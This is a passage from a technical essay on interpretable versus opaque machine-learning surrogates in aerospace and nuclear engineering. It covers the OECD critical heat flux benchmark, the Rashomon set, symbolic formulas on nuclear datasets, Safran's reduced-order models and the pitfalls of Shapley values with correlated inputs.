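| 100 | 6,000 | 5,750 | −4% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 14,750 | −39% |

An aerodynamicist can find two faults by reading the formula. It predicts −3,250 pascals in still air and stays negative up to about 36 m/s, although dynamic pressure is never negative. Its slope is also constant, at 90 pascals for each extra metre per second, whereas the true slope is $1.2V$, which rises with speed. The line therefore underestimates the pressure by a growing amount at high speeds.

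The formula also suggests a correction. An engineer who knows that the pressure should grow with the square of speed can fit $\hat{q} = aV^2$ instead and will find that $a$ is 0.6, half the density of air. Other instruments can confirm that number. The chapter *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* points out that ordinary statistical models can still represent physical quantities explicitly, whereas machine learning models do not and have too many weights for anyone to inspect.

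### Range limits and extra tests

A sceptic could reply that engineers can avoid these errors without reading the formula. Restricting the surrogate to speeds between 50 and 100 m/s would prevent the worst of them, and two extra test runs, at 20 and 200 m/s, would reveal them. An engineer could also enter a speed of zero into an opaque neural network and check whether it returned zero. That test doesn't need a simulator run, because the correct answer is already known from physics.

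When a surrogate has only one input, sceptics are right that reading its formula reveals little that a few well-chosen tests would miss. Reading the formula also takes the same knowledge of physics as choosing the tests. Either way, the surrogate should have a stated range of valid inputs.

Setting a separate limit on each input is a weaker safeguard when there are many inputs. The hybrid-electric airliner study by Saves and colleagues had 12. Testing every combination of a low and a high value for each would take 4,096 runs, about four times as many as they made. Separate limits would allow all of those combinations, including some far from any run used for fitting. Limits also cover only the quantities that someone thought to restrict. Engineers who overlooked air density would probably not have set a limit on altitude.

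A reader can check a short formula for every combination of inputs at once. For example, the formula for the straight line shows, without further tests, that it is negative at every speed below 36 m/s. This kind of check gets harder as the formula grows. If a model is too large to read, engineers have to rely on tests, which can easily miss rare failures.

### Critical heat flux

Nuclear engineers can use a large public dataset on critical heat flux to compare a model's accuracy with its physical behaviour. Critical heat flux is the heat flow per square metre at which boiling water suddenly becomes worse at cooling a hot surface, such as a fuel rod. Boiling normally removes heat very effectively, but at this limit vapour keeps the liquid away from the surface. Beyond it, the rod's temperature can rise sharply, its metal casing oxidizes faster, and the rod may fail. Reactor designers have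 to keep the heat flow below the limit by a margin.

Researchers have measured critical heat flux since 1949 but still don't fully understand it, according to Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*. Theoretical models are not accurate enough for design and safety studies, so engineers use empirical formulas, each fitted to tests of a particular fuel design over a limited range of conditions. Unlike the surrogates described so far, these formulas are fitted to experiments rather than simulator runs, so their test errors are direct evidence of how well they match reality, at least for the equipment in the experiments.

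The best-known general method is a look-up table that Groeneveld and colleagues published in 2007, although engineers call it the 2006 table. It has three inputs: the pressure, the mass flux (the mass of water flowing through each square metre per second) and the quality (roughly, the fraction of the flow that is steam). An engineer interpolates between the table's entries, which apply to a tube 8 mm wide, and then corrects for the actual diameter $D$:

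$$\text{CHF}_D = \text{CHF}_{8\,\text{mm}} \left(\frac{D}{8\ \text{mm}}\right)^{-0.5}.$$

In 2022 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency set up a task force to compare machine learning methods. In its first exercise, participants tried to outperform the look-up table. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supplied 24,579 measurements from 59 sources, collected over 60 years. All come from vertical, evenly heated tubes, between 2 and 16 mm wide and up to 20 m long, at pressures from about 1 to 200 atmospheres.

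Le Corre and colleagues gave participants the results from the table and from an example neural network with eight hidden layers and about 8,500 adjustable parameters.

| Error over the whole database | Look-up table | Example network |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square percentage error | 36.3% | 12.6% |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| Squared error divided by variance (about 1 − R²) | 0.063 | 0.022 |

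The benchmark document must have swapped the look-up table's mean absolute and root-mean-square percentage errors, because a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the mean absolute error on the same data. The spread it reports for the table also implies a root-mean-square error of 36.3%.

The researchers trained the network on a random 80% of the measurements. On the other 20%, its root-mean-square error was 13.4%, so it had not simply memorized the data. But this was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts measurements from the same laboratory, and often from the same tube, in both parts.

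### A good score without the physics

The organisers also warned participants about a trap in the data. Researchers don't measure the quality at the tube's outlet directly. They calculate it from the other measurements, including the critical heat flux itself. A model that receives all of those other quantities can run the calculation backwards. For steady flow through an evenly heated tube, the balance between the heat entering the water and the energy the water gains is

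$$\text{heat flux} = \frac{G\,D\,\Delta h}{4L},$$

where $G$ is the mass flux, $L$ is the heated length and $\Delta h$ is the energy that each kilogram of water gains on its way through. The inlet temperature, outlet quality and pressure determine $\Delta h$. The first measurement in the database comes from a tube 4 mm wide and 0.396 m long, with a mass flux of 77.5 kg/m² per second. Each kilogram of water gained about 2,213 kilojoules, so the formula gives 433 kW/m². The measured critical heat flux was 442.

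A network that learned this balance would score extremely well on unseen measurements without containing any information about when cooling fails. For a tube operating safely below the limit, its predicted limit would just be the tube's current heat flux. Le Corre and colleagues told participants to leave out at least one of the quantities in the balance, and they withheld the inlet temperature from a separate blind test. A readable formula would also have exposed the problem, but the organisers found it by considering where the data came from, before anyone had submitted a model.

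Heated length correlates with critical heat flux in the database, and the example network uses it. The organisers argue that the apparent effect has no reasonable physical justification in tubes that are very long compared with their width. They suspect that length is a proxy for something more relevant and ask participants to look for that instead. A model that relies on the correlation may lose accuracy in equipment where length and the real cause no longer vary together. The test score can't be used to detect this problem, because the correlation also holds in the test data.

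### Checking whether the trends are physical

For each model, participants also had to submit ten "slices", two for each of the five inputs. A slice varies one input in 15 equally spaced steps and keeps the other four fixed. This gives an individual conditional expectation curve, which can be computed for any model, however opaque. The organisers expected each curve to follow the trend of measurements taken under similar conditions.

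The first slice varies the diameter of a 6 m tube at a pressure of 14.7 megapascals. Some of the predictions, in kW/m², are:

| Diameter (mm) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | 1,258 | 796 | 629 | 537 | 459 | 445 |
| Example network | 658 | 305 | 450 | 377 | 484 | 439 |

Over the whole database, the network's root-mean-square error is about a third of the table's. Yet its full curve changes direction six times between 2 and 16 mm, for no obvious physical reason. The look-up table's diameter correction makes its curve fall smoothly whatever real tubes do, so the smoothness isn't evidence that the table is right. At 5 mm the two predictions differ by a factor of 2.6, and neither model's overall score shows which is closer to the truth. The slice at least shows an engineer where another measurement would be useful.

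*Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) presents preliminary results from a blind test to which researchers from 31 institutions submitted 48 models, including 30 neural networks and 17 models built from decision trees. The test had 560 measurements, about 250 of them outside the range of the training data. Within that range, the best models' errors were between a third and a half of the look-up table's. For tubes wider than 16 mm, their errors were as low as half the table's, although performance got significantly worse, as the organisers had expected. At mass fluxes above 8,000 kg/m² per second, the models could not be compared with the table.

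The slices showed no obvious overfitting in most models, and the trends with mass flux and quality were mostly consistent where there were measurements. A few models gave strangely constant results as length, pressure or mass flux changed. Where measurements were missing, the models disagreed widely, even inside the overall range of the data. The sceptic's range limit would have allowed these predictions, which is a serious problem for it. But the organisers found the disagreement by running the models and plotting the results, without having to interpret the networks themselves.

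The warning about heated length had little effect. According to the organisers, every model used heated length except those from two institutions, although a team at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm tried to address the problem by building physical constraints into its network.

None of the 48 entries was a formula found by symbolic regression. The closest were two from Idaho National Laboratory: a Kolmogorov–Arnold network and a "random forest" with one tree, which amounts to a decision tree. Either could be readable if small enough. The organisers note that a smaller model that performs well may be of more interest than a large one, although accuracy within the data range tended to improve with size.

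A second phase will make interpretability an explicit goal, alongside uncertainty quantification and the transfer of models to more complicated shapes. According to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* page, participants will have until September 2027 to submit their first results. The agency wants tools that "reveal the physical reasoning embedded in AI models". This wording implies that the models contain physical reasoning, but the use of heated length gives some reason to doubt that.

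### Hybrid models

Another approach is to correct an established formula with a network that learns the difference between the formula's estimates and the measurements. *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combined this approach with error estimates, and *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) put such models into CTF, a code that simulates the flow of water between fuel rods.

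More recent work extends from single tubes to rod bundles, which are much closer to a real reactor. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026) used an ordinary neural network and two hybrids, one based on the look-up table and the other on the Bowring correlation, an older empirical formula. The researchers trained all three on the tube database, checked them in CTF on 1,216 held-out tube measurements, and then applied them to bundles. The inputs were diameter, pressure, mass flux and local quality, so the models could not rely on heated length. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) also examines pure and hybrid models in CTF, for square bundles.

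A hybrid model, which uses a neural network to correct an older model's estimate, is partly interpretable because an engineer can calculate that estimate separately and see how much the network changes it. Where the correction is large, the prediction depends mostly on the network, so those conditions deserve closer study. The correction itself is as opaque as any other network's output, and it is not guaranteed to shrink to zero where there are no data.

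### Where does physical insight come from?

The critical heat flux models predict well, but it is less clear whether anyone learns about boiling from them. Some philosophers of science think that to learn from a model, scientists must first understand it. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle is instead a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty.

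Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which anyone can understand. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of residents. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board becomes segregated, even though a coin can stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. The model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. Whether it explains segregation in any actual city depends on how people there choose their homes, which nobody could learn by studying the model. Researchers gathered evidence about that only years later.

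Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes so routinely that a test in the records indicates little about the patient. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions. The third predicts sexual orientation from pictures on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it was 91% accurate for men and 83% accurate for women, and its creators took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones. Since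 the three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that something else must explain why they provide such different amounts of understanding.

The straight line for dynamic pressure supports part of her argument. It is as readable as a model can be, but it gets the physics wrong, and readers can tell only if they know the correct law from another source. A readable model therefore does not provide physical insight without outside evidence.

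Reading a model may still be necessary, because scientists need to know which relation to investigate before they can collect evidence about the link between the model and the world. The benchmark's organisers could question the role of heated length because they knew the models used it. If it had been one of several hundred inputs, they would probably have needed an explanation method to find it.

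Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning* that to understand why something happens, a person needs a broadly correct explanation, good reasons to accept it, and the ability to reason with it, for example to work out what would happen if conditions changed. A neural network might contain such an explanation in its weights, but its users typically don't know whether it does. They can look inside the network for quantities that appear in known laws and check that the network uses them. Beisbart calls the limitation of this method "explanation in, explanation out", because users must already know the laws.

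He does accept that scientists can learn from an opaque network by using it as an instrument. One of his examples is a surrogate for simulations of the universe, which cosmologists can run many times to find which values of the basic parameters produce the distribution of matter that astronomers observe. Similarly, engineers who calculate Sobol indices from an opaque surrogate learn how the output depends on the inputs without being able to read the function that connects them.

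Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan overstates how much machine learning models explain. In her view, these models already have an empirical connection to the world because researchers build them from data, but the causal mechanism behind the patterns they find is still unknown. She calls this gap mechanism uncertainty. Models of critical heat flux are a good example. They are based on more than 24,000 measurements, which provide plenty of evidence that the models are connected to real boiling but don't show why cooling fails when it does. The look-up table has the same limitation, even though engineers can read every entry in it.

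Accurate prediction need not come at the expense of understanding. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner deny that there is a fundamental trade-off between the two in neuroscience, although they agree that neural networks are hard to understand. In engineering, too, an accurate surrogate can help people discover regularities that they then test in other ways.

### A surrogate reveals the simulator first

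Most surrogates in aerospace and nuclear engineering imitate a simulator, so any relation an engineer finds in one describes the simulator. That relation holds in nature only if the simulator models it correctly. Palar and colleagues describe explanation as a way to understand the simulator better, and they note that the surrogate adds further uncertainty and assumptions to the simulator's own.

Suppose a simulator calculates how much the pressure rises at the nose of an aircraft, where the oncoming air comes to a stop, and treats air as incompressible. Its answer near sea level is $0.6V^2$. Symbolic regression could recover this formula exactly, with an R² of 1 in every test against the simulator. In real air, however, compression makes the pressure rise about 9% larger than this at 200 m/s and 21% larger at 300 m/s. The surrogate's formula is short and familiar, but it is wrong at high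 speed because it reproduces the simulator's error.

A readable surrogate can help expose such an error. An aerodynamicist who sees $0.6V^2$ given as a formula for fast flight will notice that it has no correction for compression, even if they have never looked at the relevant part of the simulator's code. In the airliner study by Saves and colleagues, the small effect of turbine placement similarly led the researchers to suspect that the simulator underestimated it. In both cases the explanation gives a reason to doubt the simulator, but checking whether the simulator is wrong requires a better simulator or an experiment.

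The critical heat flux models avoid part of this problem because researchers fit them to measurements. The problem returns when engineers use the models for rod bundles, because the pressure, flow and quality around each rod then come from a code such as CTF. If the code gets those conditions wrong, even a perfect critical heat flux model will give the wrong answer.

### The case from industry

Some advocates of explanation care less about physics than about whether people can justify their decisions. The Smith Institute, a British company, argues in *Trustworthy AI series, part two* that headline accuracy is not enough in safety-critical work. If an organisation cannot explain a decision that a model informed, it will struggle to defend it to a regulator, a board or its own operators. Operators may also have to justify their actions as events unfold. The institute recommends showing which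 inputs drive each output, how the output responds to changes, and how uncertain it is, while leaving final decisions to people.

The institute's main example is its own work for the National Energy System Operator, which balances electricity supply and demand in Great Britain. Operators must decide how much reserve capacity to keep available, and too little puts the supply at risk while too much wastes money. The institute supplied forecasting and optimisation models that give an explanation and an uncertainty estimate with each recommendation. It reports that operators can question the forecasts and see how the forecasts change under different assumptions.

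The Smith Institute sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It gives no figures comparing operators' decisions with and without the explanations. Operators also received uncertainty estimates with the explanations, so it is unclear how much each helped. An operator deciding how much reserve to hold may well gain more from a reliable error range than from a list of influential inputs. The accountability argument is stronger because a test score alone does not give an operator reasons for a particular decision, though an explanation can make a decision easier to defend without improving it.

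## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a model can be interpretable without giving up accuracy, although many researchers assume otherwise. She says people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of opaque ones with post-hoc explanations. She points out that an explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere, because then it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users don't know which.

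Rudin thinks interpretable models often don't predict much worse than black-box models, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages or pressures. One example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors, which US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Interpreting the results led to larger gains because it exposed mistakes in the data that the team could then correct.

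Rudin had not found a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model, though she accepted that some might exist. Her applications were in health care, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance. None of the cases she describes required a model to imitate a physics simulator.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon set, named after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. It contains every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one:

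$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models under consideration, $L$ is the loss (for example, the mean squared error on the training data), $f^*$ is the model with the lowest loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the small extra loss the user will accept. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

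Suppose 1% of the models in $\mathcal{F}$ belong to the Rashomon set, and 459 readable models are scattered through $\mathcal{F}$ at random. The chance that none of the readable models is in the set is $0.99^{459}$, or about 1%, so the set almost certainly contains at least one. If only one model in 10,000 belongs to the set, the chance that it contains a readable one falls to about 4.5%.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove results of this kind, but they admit that random scattering is artificial. Another of their theorems instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, that a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly, and that the Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models. They acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

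A model can also be mathematically simple without being readable. One of their examples approximates a smooth function with $N$ constant pieces, much as a decision tree does. With $d$ inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving that error takes twice as many pieces with one input but 4,096 times as many with 12, the number of inputs in the hybrid-electric airliner study, which would make the tree too large to read.

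*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends fitting several kinds of model to get a rough idea of whether a Rashomon set is large. If boosted trees, neural networks and linear models all perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a search for a simpler model is worthwhile. Semenova, Rudin and Parr fitted increasingly complex decision trees and polynomials to 52 public datasets, and in all 52 the training error fell at first and then levelled off.

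### Simulators have little or no noise

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) identifies noise as a cause of large Rashomon sets. In a noisy problem, the same inputs can lead to different outputs. For example, two people of the same age with the same criminal record may behave differently, and no model can predict the difference from age and criminal record alone.

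For the earlier example function, $y = 3x_1 + x_2 + 3x_1x_2$, a model that leaves out the interaction has an RMSE of 1, while the full formula has an RMSE of 0. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every result raises the RMSE of the full formula to 5 and that of the simpler model to $\sqrt{25 + 1}$, or about 5.10. The interaction is as strong as before, but leaving it out now raises the RMSE by only 2%.

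Most physics simulators give the same output for the same inputs, so their data contain no noise. Rudin says that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for problems without noise, and that complex neural networks dominate two such problems, computer vision and language processing. Her theory therefore gives engineers less reason than courts or banks to expect a surrogate that is both accurate and readable.

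Even without noise, many models can fit a few dozen simulator runs equally well. But those models may disagree between the runs, and extra runs will rule some of them out. The size of the Rashomon set also depends on $\varepsilon$, which engineers can choose to suit the task. If a preliminary design study can tolerate errors of 2%, a formula with an error of 1.5% may be as useful as a network with an error of 0.1%, especially if the simulator differs from reality by more than that.

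### Formulas against neural networks on nuclear data

Direct comparisons are the best way to settle the question for engineering, but few are available. Palar and colleagues note that surveys of surrogate modelling focus on speed and accuracy and treat transparency as secondary.

Majdi Radaideh's group at the University of Michigan trained Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on eight nuclear datasets, converted the networks into formulas, and compared the formulas with ordinary neural networks (Panczyk, Erdem and Radaideh, 2025, *Opening the Black-Box*). They used 70% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. They tried up to 200 settings for each Kolmogorov–Arnold network and took the ordinary networks' settings from an earlier study. The fuel-rod dataset had 400 simulations, and the microreactor dataset had 751, which they expanded to 3,004 cases using the reactor's symmetry.

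In the table below, a ratio under 1 means the formula had a lower RMSE than the neural network on the test data. For datasets with several outputs, the table gives the range.

| Dataset | Inputs | Outputs | Formula's RMSE ÷ network's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical heat flux (experiments) | 6 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Heat conduction in fuel | 7 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Small light-water reactor core | 9 | 5 | 0.65 to 1.9 |
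| Fuel rod during a power increase | 13 | 4 | 0.64 to 1.6 |
| Microreactor | 8 | 4 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| Research reactor, split into three regions | 6 | 22 | 0.93 to 5.9 (nine outputs reported) |
| Control-rod ejection accident | 4 | 4 | 0.84 to 2.3 |
| Neutron multiplication in a fuel assembly | 8 | 1 | 0.71 |

The formulas had the lower RMSE for 13 of the 29 reported outputs, so neither method was clearly better overall. The formulas were less accurate when there were many outputs. A single Kolmogorov–Arnold network for all 22 powers in the research reactor reached an average R² of only 0.74 after conversion to formulas. Splitting the reactor into regions greatly improved accuracy, but in one region the formulas' RMSE was still two to six times the network's. Even there, the average error was at most 0.25%, which may be small enough for many purposes.

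Panczyk and colleagues left out random forests, decision trees and support vector machines because these had not matched the accuracy of neural networks on the same problems. By the rule of thumb above, this gap suggests the Rashomon sets were fairly small.

#### The critical heat flux result

The formula for critical heat flux had a mean absolute percentage error of 7.1%, against 1.5% for the network. This difference is hard to see from R², which was 0.990 for the formula and 0.999 for the network.

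This is not a fair test of how well either model predicts the failure of cooling. Both received all six quantities in the heat balance, so they could calculate the answer from it, as the benchmark's organisers had warned. The organisers' example network, which had five inputs, had a root-mean-square percentage error of 13.4% on unseen measurements, compared with 2.1% for the Michigan network. The heat balance is the most likely reason for the improvement. The extra input also turned a noisy problem into a nearly deterministic one, and under Rudin's theory, simple models are less likely to match complex ones on such problems.

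The formula contains a clue to this problem. With the mass flux $G$ and the heated length $L$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one of its terms includes

$$0.39\log(7.0\,G + 0.02) - 0.40\log(1.6\,L + 0.004).$$

Apart from a constant, this is close to $0.4\log(G/L)$, and the heat balance also depends on $G/L$. The resemblance would give an engineer a good reason to check the inputs, though it doesn't prove that the model uses the heat balance.

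Panczyk and colleagues instead conclude that the formula captured real physical relations while the network was only statistically accurate. Their evidence is that the formula had higher SHAP values than the network for pressure and outlet quality. This evidence is weak, because when several inputs carry overlapping information, a model can use any of them and predict equally well.

#### Are the formulas readable?

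Converting the network into a formula lowered the average R² for the small light-water core from 0.960 to 0.906, more than doubling the share of unexplained variance. R² barely changed for most of the other datasets.

Many of the formulas are also long. One for the light-water core needs seven auxiliary expressions to fit on the page. The researchers chose the conversion setting that most favoured accuracy over simplicity, and they call a model interpretable if a person can reproduce its calculation. Palar and colleagues set a stricter standard, which also requires the model's behaviour to be comprehensible. The study is therefore better evidence that a formula can match a neural network than that a short formula can match one.

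The heat-conduction formula is shorter and was more accurate than the network, with an R² of 0.996 against 0.953. It predicts the temperature at the centre of the fuel from only four of the seven inputs. It correctly omits the fuel's radius, which drops out of the equation at the centre. But it also omits the inlet temperature and the heat capacity, both of which affect the true temperature.

A worse fault is that one term in the formula changes sign when the heat produced per unit length passes about 54% of its range, and the predicted temperature then jumps by about a third of its range. The equations that generated the data have no such jump. The high test score suggests that few test cases were close to it. An engineer could find this fault by reading the formula, but someone who chose the model by R² alone would miss it.

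### When the output is a whole field

All of these models predict between one and 22 numbers. Many simulators instead calculate a field, such as the pressure at every point around a wing. They do this on a mesh, which divides the space into small cells. When the shape of the wing changes, the number and positions of the mesh points can change too, so a formula would have no fixed list of inputs and outputs. Engineers could fit a formula for lift alone if a few numbers described the wing's shape, but that formula wouldn't show where the airflow separates from the surface.

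Casenave (2025), in *Learning Large Scale Industrial Physics Simulations*, describes how the French aerospace company Safran deals with such problems. One approach is a reduced-order model, which builds each field from a small number of fixed patterns:

$$u(s) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} a_k\,\phi_k(s).$$

Here $u(s)$ is the value of the field at position $s$, each $\phi_k$ is a pattern covering the whole part, and $a_k$ is its strength. Engineers run the simulator many times and use a compression method to extract the patterns that best reproduce the results. For a new case, Safran's physical reduced-order models solve the simulator's own equations but allow only solutions that combine these patterns, which leaves far fewer unknowns. The models also save time by evaluating the material behaviour at selected points instead of across the whole mesh.

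Safran used this method to study how uncertain temperatures affect stress and permanent deformation in high-pressure turbine blades. The 200 simulations needed to build the model took 7 days and 9 hours on 48 processor cores. The model then evaluated 1,008 more cases about 600 times faster than the simulator, with errors of 1–2%.

Engineers can interpret parts of a reduced-order model, though they can't check the whole model at a glance as they might a formula. They can plot each pattern on the blade and see how strongly it contributes to a prediction. The model keeps the simulator's governing equations and material laws, so engineers can check these in the usual way. Safran also measures how far the reconstructed stresses depart from the material law at the selected points. This mismatch correlates strongly with the prediction error, so it can trigger new simulations when the error is likely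 to be too large.

These advantages shrink when the main feature of a field moves. If a narrow peak can appear in many places, the model needs many patterns to represent it, which makes the model slower and harder to read. To address this, Safran sorts the simulations into groups, builds a separate reduced-order model for each, and uses a classifier to choose which model to use. In a test with moving peaks, sorting the results by their overall difference put all the weak peaks in one group, wherever they were. Sorting by shape and ignoring strength grouped peaks in the same position, so each group needed fewer patterns.

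#### A partly readable model beats deep learning

Physical reduced-order models are difficult to use when shapes change freely, because results on different meshes are hard to compare. Safran developed the Mesh Morphing Gaussian Process for these problems. It deforms every mesh into a common shape, transfers the fields to a common mesh, and compresses both the shapes and the fields into a few numbers. Gaussian processes then predict the field's numbers from the shape's numbers and other inputs, such as air speed.

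Safran entered this method in a competition to predict two-dimensional airflow around wing sections using the AirfRANS dataset. The organisers scored accuracy, speed and physical quantities such as lift and drag, and one of the two test sets went beyond the conditions in the training data. Safran's method won with 81.29 points out of 100, ahead of a graph neural network with 66.81. It won even though it was only about 27 times faster than the simulator, while the runner-up was about 570 times faster.

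Casenave describes the method as interpretable, but this is only partly true. Engineers can inspect the deformation and the patterns, and the Gaussian processes provide uncertainty estimates. The air speed at the wing's surface is zero in every training simulation, so it is also zero in every pattern and every prediction. But the relation between the shape and the strengths of the patterns is as hard to interpret as in any other Gaussian process.

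The result still counts against the idea that the most accurate model must be the most opaque. Much of the method's success probably comes from engineers' knowledge of how to line up one wing section with another. Relying on that knowledge is also a limitation, because engineers have to design the deformation separately for each application. The method also assumes that all the shapes have the same topology, so it couldn't directly compare a part with one hole to a part with two.

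### When is the trade-off small, and when is it real?

An interpretable surrogate is likely to be nearly as accurate as a more complex model when it predicts one or a few quantities from inputs with clear physical meaning, and when the output changes smoothly with those inputs. Noisy measurements make the difference in accuracy smaller, and a generous error tolerance makes it matter less. With few simulator runs, the complex model may be no more accurate.

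An interpretable model is likely to be less accurate when engineers have many noise-free runs, need very small errors, and face strong interactions among many inputs. A short formula also isn't an option when the model has to predict many outputs, such as whole fields on changing shapes, so engineers realistically have to choose between partly readable models and opaque ones. The loss of accuracy also depends on how short the model has to be. Most of the Michigan formulas would probably become less accurate if someone cut them to a length an engineer could check.

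Engineers can measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability directly for a particular surrogate. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Surrogate builders could do this with relatively little extra work, because they already have the simulator runs, which are usually the most demanding part. The comparison should include a serious attempt at the interpretable model, which can take considerable computation and expertise, because using a default decision tree or a straight line would make the trade-off look larger than it is.

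## Can explanations be wrong, and do people decide better with them?

Engineers can keep an accurate but opaque surrogate and add a post-hoc explanation of how it behaves, which seems to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and readability. The explanation is useful only if it is faithful to the model and helps people make better decisions.

### Credit for an input the model ignores

Shapley values are fairly easy to interpret when the inputs vary independently, but engineering inputs often don't. Palar and colleagues name highly correlated inputs as one reason explanation methods are difficult to apply to engineering simulations.

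Suppose a surrogate predicts the drag on an aircraft at a fixed speed. It receives the altitude $x_1$ and the air density $x_2$, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, but it uses only the density:

$$\hat{f} = 100 + 10x_2.$$

Air gets thinner with height, so suppose the correlation between the two inputs is −0.9, which makes the average density at altitude $x_1$ equal to $-0.9x_1$. On one flight, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. The surrogate predicts 90, which is 10 below its average, so the Shapley values of the two inputs must sum to −10.

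The result depends on how the method handles inputs it has not fixed yet. The conditional method averages over the values that normally occur alongside the fixed ones. If it fixes altitude first, the expected density drops to −0.9 and the average prediction falls from 100 to 91, a change of −9. If it fixes altitude after density, the prediction doesn't change. The Shapley value of altitude is the mean of −9 and 0, or −4.5, so altitude gets 45% of the credit even though the surrogate doesn't use it.

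Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for a weighted sum of two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$:

$$\phi_1 = w_1x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\left(w_2x_1 - w_1x_2\right).$$

When $w_1 = 0$, the model ignores the first input, but $\frac{r}{2}w_2x_1$ remains.

Some researchers don't consider this an error. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses the conditional method, on the view that its values reflect the information each input carries. One could indeed predict the drag fairly well from the altitude alone. But these values would mislead an engineer who wants to know what the surrogate calculates.

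Rozenfeld objects that the conditional method treats correlation as causation. He shows that, for two inputs, it averages the results of two opposite causal assumptions. For the drag example, the possible answers are:

| Method | Altitude | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| Causal, if altitude determines density | −9 | −1 |
| Causal, if density determines altitude | 0 | −10 |
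| Marginal (treats the inputs as independent) | 0 | −10 |

An aircraft meets thinner air because it climbs, so an engineer who wants to understand the flight could reasonably choose −9 and −1. An engineer who is checking the surrogate needs 0 and −10. Readers can't tell which of these purposes a chart serves if it is labelled only "Shapley values".

### Conditions that cannot occur

Rozenfeld recommends the marginal method, which always gives an unused input a value of zero. However, because it varies the inputs independently, it runs the surrogate on combinations such as a high altitude with sea-level density. The simulator runs would not normally include such combinations, so the surrogate has to extrapolate.

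To see why this matters, suppose that altitude determines density exactly, with $x_2 = -x_1$, and consider a second surrogate:

$$\hat{g} = 100 + 20x_1 + 30x_2.$$

$\hat{g}$ gives the same prediction as $\hat{f}$ in every condition that can occur. But for the flight above, the marginal Shapley values are 0 and −10 for $\hat{f}$, and 20 and −30 for $\hat{g}$. An engineer might conclude that $\hat{g}$ relies heavily on altitude and wrongly predicts more drag higher up. The explanation matches the formula, but the surrogates differ only in conditions that no aircraft will meet.

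Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem that researchers can at least partly fix. Surrogate builders can often do this because they choose the simulator runs. If they vary each input independently, the correlations nearly vanish and the conditional and marginal methods agree. They can't do this with existing measurements, such as the critical heat flux database, where the heat balance links the inputs, or with the state of a reactor during an accident, where pressures and temperatures change together.

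### Explanations that disagree or change

Other measures of importance can give different answers. *Feature Importance* (2023) examines LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), which measures how much accuracy a model loses when researchers refit it without one input. In the drag example, where density and altitude have a correlation of −0.9, removing density would reduce the explained variance by only 19%, because altitude is a good substitute. Removing altitude would not reduce it at all. If the correlation were perfect, LOCO would give both inputs an importance of zero, even though density completely determines the drag.

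Correlation also makes some explanations less stable. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) tests the conditional method on the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, with every input equal to 1. When the inputs are independent, their Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. As the correlation between $x_2$ and $x_3$ approaches 1, their values both approach 2.5. The estimates also need more samples to converge when the correlation is stronger, so two calculations that use few samples may give different values.

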